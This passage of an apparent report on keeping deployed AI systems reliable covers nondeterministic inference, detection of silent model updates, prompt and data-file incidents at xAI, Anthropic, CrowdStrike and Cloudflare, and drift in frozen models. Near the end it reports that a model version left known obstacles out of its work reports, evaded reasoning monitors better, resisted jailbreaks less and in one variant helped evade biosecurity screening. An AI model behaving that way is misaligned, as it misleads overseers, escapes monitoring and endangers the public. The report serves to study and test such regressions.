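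Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a particular answer would break. On exam questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence was lower for a broken answer than for an intact one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In use, however, nobody knows which of the old answers were right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two versions' word probabilities often worked better. No sign worked best for every task or update.

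In three trials, the riskiest 10% of requests were also sent back to the old model. The better warning sign in each trial caught between 29% and 40% of the broken answers. Accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right.

### A result that would settle it

The argument for partial retesting of models would be strong if a method could identify the kinds of case that an update might affect, as a safe impact analysis does for code. The method would have to do this before each update in a long series. Independent testers would then run the old and new versions on fresh cases of other kinds, in the proportions that users send them, and count the negative flips.

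If a model always gave the same answer to the same input, 3,000 supposedly unaffected cases without a flip would show with 95% confidence that the update broke fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. Sixty updates in a row with that result would show, with the same confidence, that the method fails on fewer than one update in twenty. For a model whose answers vary, the testers would also have to run the old version repeatedly and compare its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in Chen and colleagues' data the same version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, so some flips would appear even without an update.

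If flips occurred about as often outside the named group as inside it, partial retesting would have no basis, and each new version would need the full set of tests. Even if flips were much less common outside the group, that would justify partial retesting only for ordinary failures. Testers would still have to search every version separately for rare but grave faults.

None of the experiments above meets this standard. Sheng and Lu came closest, but they chose their warning signs after seeing the results, and fitted and tested each one on the same update. A developer would have to settle on the method before the new version existed.

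## Whether anyone can tell exactly which system is running

Testers who compare an old version with a new one need to know which version they are running. Five days before a Shuttle launch, two contractors could check this by comparing the orbiter's memory units bit by bit with their own copies. A clinic whose letter-sorter uses a supplier's model over the internet cannot make this check, because the weights, the serving software and the computers stay with the supplier. The clinic can compare only the answers it receives, and the same model may answer the same letter differently on two occasions, so a different answer does not prove that anything has changed.

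### Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.

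If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score.

Without this kind of randomness, the answers ought to be identical, but in practice they still vary because rounding makes a sum depend on how the additions are grouped. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234 from the first addition and rounds that to 1,230. The other two 4s are lost the same way, so the total is 1,230. If two processors each add one pair, they get 1,230 and 8. The sum of those is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

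Real processors keep more digits, but they also do far more additions to produce each score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example of eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that the results vary mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software decides how to divide the additions according to the size of the batch. A common explanation, that the processors inside a graphics chip finish at unpredictable moments and so make the order of addition random, is mostly wrong. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

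*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processing units. When one request is alone, the software splits its additions between the units to keep both busy. With four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds their numbers in order. In the example above, the clinic's letter would score 1,240 on a quiet server and 1,230 on a busy one, and the clinic cannot tell how busy the server is.

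Such differences change the model's choice of token only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model produced an answer, describes another cause of differences in large models that use only part of their weights for each token, where the part used can depend on the other requests in the batch.

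### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and a user would hardly notice the difference, but a test requiring identical text would fail.

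The company changed the software to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the software always cuts a long sum into pieces of the same length instead of choosing the length to suit the load. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The deterministic software was slower because it could no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. Answering 1,000 short requests with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon described a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

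Researchers have since tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and its output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. Its own method writes the answer quickly, checks it with a slower, repeatable calculation, and goes back if the two disagree.

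Zhao and colleagues found a way to keep most of the fast software. They noticed that most of its operations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore always calculates as if 256 requests were present, filling the empty places with dummies, and processes each new prompt separately. One step of generating text for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with the ordinary software, 88.4 with the method that fixes the order of addition, and 32.6 with theirs. On a nearly idle server, the dummies waste so much work that their method can be slower than fixing the order of addition.

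They tested it by running 32 prompts separately and then together on each of three large models, and every answer matched. Each answer was at most eight tokens long, whereas the answers about Feynman matched for 102 tokens before they differed. But the team also checked that the probabilities matched exactly, which is a stricter test, and gave a mathematical argument for the result. The guarantee holds only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips stay the same.

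### Repeatable answers to different wording

A repeatable system can still be hard to predict. Suppose the clinic's letter-sorter is deterministic and flags a letter that says "chest pain on climbing stairs". It will flag that letter every time, but it may always miss one that says "tightness in the chest, worse on the stairs". The tester learns no more from running the first letter 100 times than from running it once, and learns nothing about the second letter.

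In the search-grading comparison described earlier, changing the instructions changed GPT-4o Mini's agreement with people by almost 17 points. The two sets of instructions differed by more than a few words, but the model was the same. Random rounding cannot explain a gap that large, and a deterministic server would not have removed it.

Conventional software has the same weakness in a milder form. The STS-28 data exposed a guidance fault in deterministic code that had behaved correctly with four years of earlier data. A programmer can at least read such code to find the condition that triggers the fault, whereas testers of a neural network have to vary the wording of its input and see what happens.

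### Testing identity from outputs

Outsiders can allow for random variation by comparing two collections of answers instead of two single answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for services that offer open models, whose weights anyone can download. The tester collects answers from the published weights and checks whether the service's answers could plausibly come from the same model.

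1. The tester picks 20 to 25 prompts that resemble the intended use and collects about ten answers to each from the service, and as many from the reference.
2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the places where they have the same token.
3. If the two sources are the same model, an answer from the service should match a reference answer about as often as two reference answers match each other.
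4. To find out whether a shortfall could be due to chance, the program can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ as much as the real ones.

When the researchers deliberately altered models, the test typically detected the alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantisation. It also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is further evidence that training a model on one kind of text changes its output on other kinds.

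Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered over the internet by one company, in the summer of 2024. The companies offered all 31 as versions of Llama, Meta's open model, but 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as Meta's differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that change a model's output. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and states that no company in the test saw the results before publication.

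A failed test does not show that the service is worse, since on coding problems the measured difference between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. Passing is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and flagged several, but it warns that a pass should not certify a service because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A sample of 250 answers would also have about a 78% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

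A supplier could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the approved weights produced it. For a customer who never sees the weights, this would be the nearest equivalent to the Shuttle's comparison. Generating the proofs is still too slow for ordinary use, since one system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Detecting silent updates

The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so the clinic would have no reference copy to run. It could still save answers from the day it approved the service and later test whether new answers come from the same distribution. But it is difficult to do this often enough to notice a silent update soon after it happens. DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

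*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. It uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return along with the text. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of those probabilities. The values vary slightly between requests because of rounding, but their averages stay steady until the system changes. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

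The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes, although the team counted only shifts far outside each endpoint's usual variation. The method also cannot tell a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through one large gateway returned probabilities.

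Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a method that needs only the model's output text. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature 0, rounding noise then makes the model output sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

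They used up to five such prompts for each endpoint and asked each prompt three times a day. If the tie still holds and each token is equally likely, the three answers to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts will each give three matching answers on about one day in 1,000.

Over 23 days the method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who checked only the model's name in the request would have missed the replacement.

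A dishonest supplier could try to recognise such monitoring requests and answer them from the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, since it would create inconsistencies that others might find, and discovery would harm the supplier more than an undisclosed update would. Ordinary restrictions can also interfere with monitoring. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring a minimum of 16 tokens per answer on some models that customers reached through the same gateway, which ruled out one-token requests there.

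### Three faults with no new model

Even the supplier may not know exactly what it is running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. In each case, engineers had changed the systems around the models without meaning to change the answers.

- From 5 August, the software that distributes requests sent some of those for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in the balancing of load sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%.
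- On 25 August, engineers put a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious errors in computer code. The company reversed the change on 2 September.
- At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks each token. The new code exposed an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, and sometimes the likeliest token dropped out of consideration altogether.

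The compiler bug had been present for months. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. The rewrite in August fixed what they believed was the cause, so they removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper bug. As with the OI-33 fix on the Shuttle, a correct repair caused a failure because of a dependency nobody had recorded. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

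Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The test results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The company has promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

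The first of these faults would also have been nearly invisible to an outsider. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 250 answers would include about two from the wrong servers. The routing also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so most users would have seen no problem while a few saw it repeatedly. The weights would presumably have matched an approved copy throughout, because nothing in the account suggests that they changed.

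### Identical answers or a stable distribution

The assurance argument for a learned system usually concerns a rate, such as the letter-sorter's one miss in 1,000. If the distribution of answers to the clinic's letters stays the same, so does the rate, even if individual answers change. This is the main reason to think a stable distribution is enough. Requiring only a stable distribution also suits the way companies work. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on each, and none of the repeatable methods described above guarantees identical answers across different hardware.

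Identical answers obtained by setting the temperature to 0 can also make a model look more certain than it is. If the model gives "urgent" a 51% chance and "routine" 49%, the software will choose "urgent" every time, hiding the near tie. Gao and colleagues similarly criticize audits at temperature 0 because they check only the most likely answer, although customers often use the model with sampling switched on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and treats variation between answers as essential to how these models work and deterministic inference as harmful.

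However, a system can sample its answers at random and still be repeatable. Zhao and colleagues generate the random numbers for each request from a seed that the customer supplies. A tester can run a letter with 100 different seeds to see how often the model flags it, then repeat any of those runs exactly. This answers most of the objection, and the main remaining arguments against identical answers are cost and varied hardware.

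The argument for exact reproducibility is that noise hides faults. Thinking Machines Lab complains that engineers excuse small numerical differences because the systems are probabilistic anyway. In one of its reinforcement learning experiments, training collapsed partway through when the arithmetic differed slightly between the copy of the model generating answers and the copy being trained. Training succeeded when the arithmetic matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also solved the problem.

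A change is much easier to detect when a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose an update alters the answers to 1% of prompts. If the service is repeatable, a customer with 300 saved prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer, which is enough to prove that something changed. But suppose the service's answers vary on 2.8% of repeated questions even without an update, which is the lower of the two rates measured on the 2023 GPT models. About eight of the 300 answers will then differ anyway, and three more will not stand out. After an accident, an investigator could also rerun the letter that a repeatable system had missed and reproduce the error. A system that flags the same letter nine times in ten would probably flag it on the second attempt and hide the error.

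A changed answer does not show that the system has got worse. Replacing one kind of chip with another could alter many answers without changing the miss rate. NASA could insist on explaining every difference in a flight load because it expected almost none, while a supplier that changes its servers every week would have many to explain. The clinic's claim therefore requires only that the distribution of answers stay stable, and checking whether answers repeat exactly is useful mainly as a sensitive way to detect unintended changes.

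A supplier can get much of that benefit without making every answer repeatable. Before each software change, it could run a set of prompts on fixed hardware and check that the answers exactly match stored ones. This test might well have exposed the missing tokens in August 2025 if it had used one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug. It would not have exposed the routing fault, because each server was working as configured but requests were going to the wrong servers. To catch that fault, test requests have to travel through the live service by the same route as customers' requests. Methods such as *LLM-42* can make only selected requests repeatable, but a test request that is handled differently from customers' requests is weaker evidence about how the service handles theirs.

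## Prompts, settings and data files that change behaviour while the model stays the same

A company can run exactly the weights it tested and still change what its system does, because a deployed model also takes in prompts, settings and data files every time it runs. The weights resemble a Shuttle operational increment, and these other inputs resemble the I-loads that adapted the increment to a particular flight.

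If the clinic built its letter-sorter on a language model, the system prompt would describe what counts as urgent. A router might send short letters to a small, cheap model and long ones to a larger one. A reasoning-effort setting would control how much the model reasons about a letter before answering. The model might also call tools, such as a program that looks up the patient's age, and read documents retrieved at that moment, such as the hospital's referral guidelines. It might keep a memory of nurses' earlier corrections. The supplier could change some of these and the clinic others. The guidelines would change whenever a hospital committee revised them, and the committee would probably not think of this as changing software.

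### Instructions that nobody approved

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the bot's system prompt without permission, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists and courts widely dispute, in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that it had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it.

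heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the fault lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how anyone had obtained such access unnoticed. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

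At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the bot failed again after xAI updated code that handled requests before they reached the model. The update unexpectedly restored a set of retired instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed in the morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours until the company switched the bot off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it replied to extremist posts in an extremist tone.

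The retired lines may not have been the whole cause. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, Czopek (2025) notes that xAI had added a line to its published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The same instructions might have done less harm with a different model.

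Behaviour can also change without anyone at the company editing anything. The next version, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". It also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI responded by adding sentences to the prompt (Willison, 2025). One was an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity, which xAI soon had to extend with the words "even when asked".

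### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the models.

| Change | Checks before release | Effect | Time in place |
|---|---|---|---|
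| 4 March: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten delays | Tests showed slightly worse results and much faster answers | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
| 26 March: old reasoning deleted once from any session idle for over an hour | Code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model lost track of why it had made its edits | 15 days |
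| 16 April: a prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | Several weeks of tests, which showed no decline | One test in a wider set later showed a 3% drop on two models | 4 days |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and explained it in a message inside the product. The tests had measured the trade-off roughly correctly, but the company misjudged what its users wanted. Users could raise the effort setting themselves, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

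The second change was an ordinary code bug that caused problems by altering what the model read. It passed more kinds of checks than many prompt changes get. The tests missed it partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and because an unrelated display change hid it in most staff sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change shows how hard it is to measure the effect of one sentence. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks, and adding a sentence to its prompt lowers the rate to 77%. Testers would need about 2,900 tasks for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, but a suite of a few hundred tasks would still often miss the drop.

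Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models themselves did not cause them.

### Data files that crashed computers

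CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, part of which runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new versions of Falcon go through automated and manual tests, then use by the company's own staff, then release to early adopters. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out data files with patterns for recognising new kinds of attack. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release the files in stages.

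CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused crashes around the world. In February 2024 the company added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no crashes as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not read the missing value. The test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April.

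On 19 July a new file put a real pattern in the 21st field. The validator relied on the written definition, which specified 21 values, and passed the file. Customers' computers then tried to read a value beyond the end of the list and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines already stuck restarting. Ten days after the failure, about 99% of the usual number of machines were connected again.

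CrowdStrike stresses that these patterns are separate from its machine-learning models. But at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, a similar file was used by a learned model. The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, or bot. The file lists the model's features, the traits it uses to make the prediction. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine on its network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

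On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's access permissions, so the query could now read a second copy of the tables and returned duplicate entries. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file normally listed about 60 features and that the software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Many websites were unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare's older software did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

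The team first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so the query, run every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one. Engineers eventually stopped the updates and put an old file back.

Seventeen days later Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers were gradually releasing a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw, and an internal test tool could not handle the new size. They switched the tool off through a settings system that reached every server within seconds, and this triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) said that releasing settings in stages, as it had planned to do after the November outage, would have helped, but that work was unfinished.

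### Comparison with launch-vehicle data

The launch-vehicle errors involved wrong values in a valid format that were entered late and checked less thoroughly than code. The newer cases fit this pattern to different degrees.

| Case | Valid format | Wrong value | Late entry | Lighter checks than code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, it broke company policy | Went straight into the live bot | A review existed, but someone bypassed it |
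| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, xAI had retired the lines | Came back with an update to other code | Unclear from xAI's account |
| Claude Code word limit | Yes | Arguable, since it shortened answers at some cost in quality | Released with a new model after weeks of tests | Yes, the tests were too narrow |
| CrowdStrike | Yes, the validator passed it | No, the code was not ready for it | Months after the code | Yes, much lighter |
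| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Readable, but too long | Yes, duplicate entries | A new file every five minutes | Yes, it went to every machine at once |

CrowdStrike's failure is closer to Ariane 501 or the STS-28 values than to a misplaced decimal point, because the new pattern was legitimate but reached code that earlier data had never fully tested. The four successful releases in spring 2024 were falsely reassuring, as Fregat's 60 earlier flights had been.

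The comparison with flight data works less well for prompts. An I-load has a unit and an allowed range, but a sentence in a prompt usually has neither. Anthropic's line did contain numbers with a unit, but nobody could calculate from a limit of 25 words how it would affect the quality of the code. The effect of a sentence also depends on the model, and Anthropic now tells its engineers to restrict model-specific instructions to the models they were written for. It can depend on the other sentences too, since Anthropic found that the word limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time takes 40 runs of the test suite, and removing every pair of lines takes another 780.

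Under the aviation standard DO-178C, a developer could not verify a prompt separately from its model, because nobody can show that a language model correctly handles arbitrary text. The developer would have to test the two together after every change to either.

Some other loaded data is easier to check. A program can count the features in Cloudflare's file and look for duplicates, much as it would check the range of an I-load. A reasoning-effort setting has only a few possible values, so testers can try them all. Retrieved documents and stored memory are the hardest to check because the text may not exist during testing, and testers cannot set a numerical range for it in advance, as Shuttle engineers could for wind corrections. A clinic could at least let its letter-sorter retrieve only the hospital's own guidelines, and repeat the tests when the hospital revises them.

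### Evidence for the new controls

Publishing prompts has so far done more to explain failures than to prevent them. In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few large developers that published theirs, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI's promise to publish did not prevent the July failure, but it let journalists and programmers see which sentences had changed. A published file also shows only what the company intended to send. A stronger check would be to compare the full text that reaches the model with an approved copy, as NASA's contractors did with the orbiter's memory. Prompts are short, so this would take little effort, and it would probably have flagged both Grok changes. It would not have flagged Anthropic's word limit, which the company had approved.

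The evidence for review is mixed. Someone got around xAI's process, and several human and automated reviewers passed Anthropic's deletion bug. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Its newest model found the bug when it could also read the related code, and the previous model did not. This result is encouraging, but a single bug that engineers already knew about is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the reviewer would find.

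Staged release has better evidence behind it. In February 2026, as part of its programme to make changes safer, Cloudflare deployed an automated task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a badly formed request made the task treat every block as ready for deletion. The task worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. Full recovery still took until late that evening.

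Cloudflare completed that programme in spring 2026. Most settings now go out in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback, and software that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare says these measures would have avoided both of its 2025 outages. The claim is plausible because both faults caused errors as soon as they reached a machine, but it is the company's own judgement about failures it already understood.

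Staged release delays updates, but security companies want to send out new patterns quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged release of settings does not make much sense for smaller companies, because building it slows their other work.

Staging is much less effective against faults that produce no error message. A monitor that checks for crashes would let a 3% drop in coding quality through to everyone. In response, Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will also spend longer in limited use before wider release. Overlapping staged releases can make the cause of a problem harder to find, as happened with both the Claude Code complaints and Cloudflare's alternating files. Developers can make the cause easier to find by recording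 which prompt, settings and data files produced each answer.

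## What it costs to keep a model frozen

Most of the controls above work best when the model does not change, but an unchanging model becomes outdated. Critics of freezing press this objection hardest, and NASA once conceded a version of it. In 1990, when the Shuttle was about to get new computers, NASA's safety panel urged the agency to start planning their replacements. NASA replied that designing, testing and certifying a computer for crewed flight took so long that the machine was practically guaranteed to be obsolete for most of its working life. Engineers had begun designing the new computer in January 1984, and NASA planned to fly it first in October 1990 and expected it to last 15 years.

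The Shuttle's computers were obsolete only in that better ones existed. Gravity and the atmosphere stayed the same, and whatever differed between missions went into the I-loads. A learned model's weights hold patterns from the years when its developers collected the training data, but the people it describes keep changing.

### Risk models and changing patients

Medicine has good measurements of how frozen models become less accurate. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of dying soon after heart surgery. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites it as a case of calibration drift, in which predicted rates move away from actual ones. For example, if a formula gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk each, it predicts about 50 deaths. If surgeons improve and only 30 die, the formula may still rank the patients correctly, but it overstates their risk.

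*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* measured the decline over a decade. It used 1999–2000 as the reference period and tested models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease on patients from the following ten years. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later falls ill than to one who does not, where guessing scores 0.5. All the models generally got worse as the gap from the reference period grew, more so for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. The machine-learned models lost more of their original accuracy than the older statistical formulas and ended up no better at ranking later patients by risk.

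Recent studies of smaller models vary a lot. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, a study of cancer patients at a single centre, reports an AUC of 0.763 on the training patients and 0.663 on later ones. Part of that fall is not due to time, since the model scored only 0.724 on unseen patients from the original period.

A sudden change can do much more damage. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* tested models that predict when callers will hang up. Fewer callers hung up after the centre reorganised its staff. Basic models trained on earlier calls then scored between 0.32 and 0.38, worse than guessing, while models trained on calls from after the change scored 0.72 to 0.77. Adding operational data to one of the early models raised its score to 0.715, so a model decays more slowly if its inputs include whatever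 is likely to change.

Monitoring only a model's inputs can also miss drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied an unmodified model to 152 later patients, who did not differ significantly from the original ones on any of its inputs. The model still ranked them well by risk, with an AUC of 0.88, but it overestimated their risk and its probabilities were too extreme.

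According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, most studies of drift use registries or research data rather than the records of models in live use. In live use, acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes it predicts. If the clinic sees flagged patients sooner and they recover, its records will link letters like theirs to good outcomes, and a model retrained on those records might stop flagging such letters.

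Some decay is easy to repair. A developer can correct a risk score's calibration by adjusting how the final number turns into a probability, without changing the rest of the model. If the adjustment never reverses the order of two scores, neither the ranking nor the evidence for it changes. No equally simple correction exists for a language model whose facts are out of date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with knowledge up to June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 November 2027. If a customer uses it until then, its knowledge will be 17 months old. Retrieved documents can supply newer facts, but they need their own checks.

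### Waiting for a repair

A freeze also delays the repair of faults that everyone knows about. Suppose version A of the letter-sorter misses two urgent letters a week because one hospital has changed its layout, and the developer has a fix. If requalification takes six weeks, A misses 12 more letters in the meantime. A one-week check would reduce that to two. But suppose the hurried version has a 10% chance of a new fault that costs about 12 letters before the nurse's Friday sample reveals it. The quick route then costs, on average,

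2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.2 letters.

On these numbers the quick route is better. The clinic could also keep A frozen and have a person read every letter in the new layout until the fix is ready. The Shuttle's control board did something similar when it accepted a fault for flight with a note warning users. A workaround like this only works if staff can recognise the affected cases, as they can with a new layout.

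Attackers make it riskier to delay updates. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. The National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The evidence that a system is secure can therefore go out of date even if its configuration and users stay the same.

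However, updates bring new weaknesses along with fixes. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed the version OpenAI withheld in September, behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found it less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and adjusted what the model refuses. A customer who stayed on GPT-6 Astra avoided these regressions but missed the improvements.

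SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another regression. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening when the outer filters were switched off. A comparable early version of GPT-6 Astra did not have this problem. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault weakened only one layer of protection.

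### Models that learn in use

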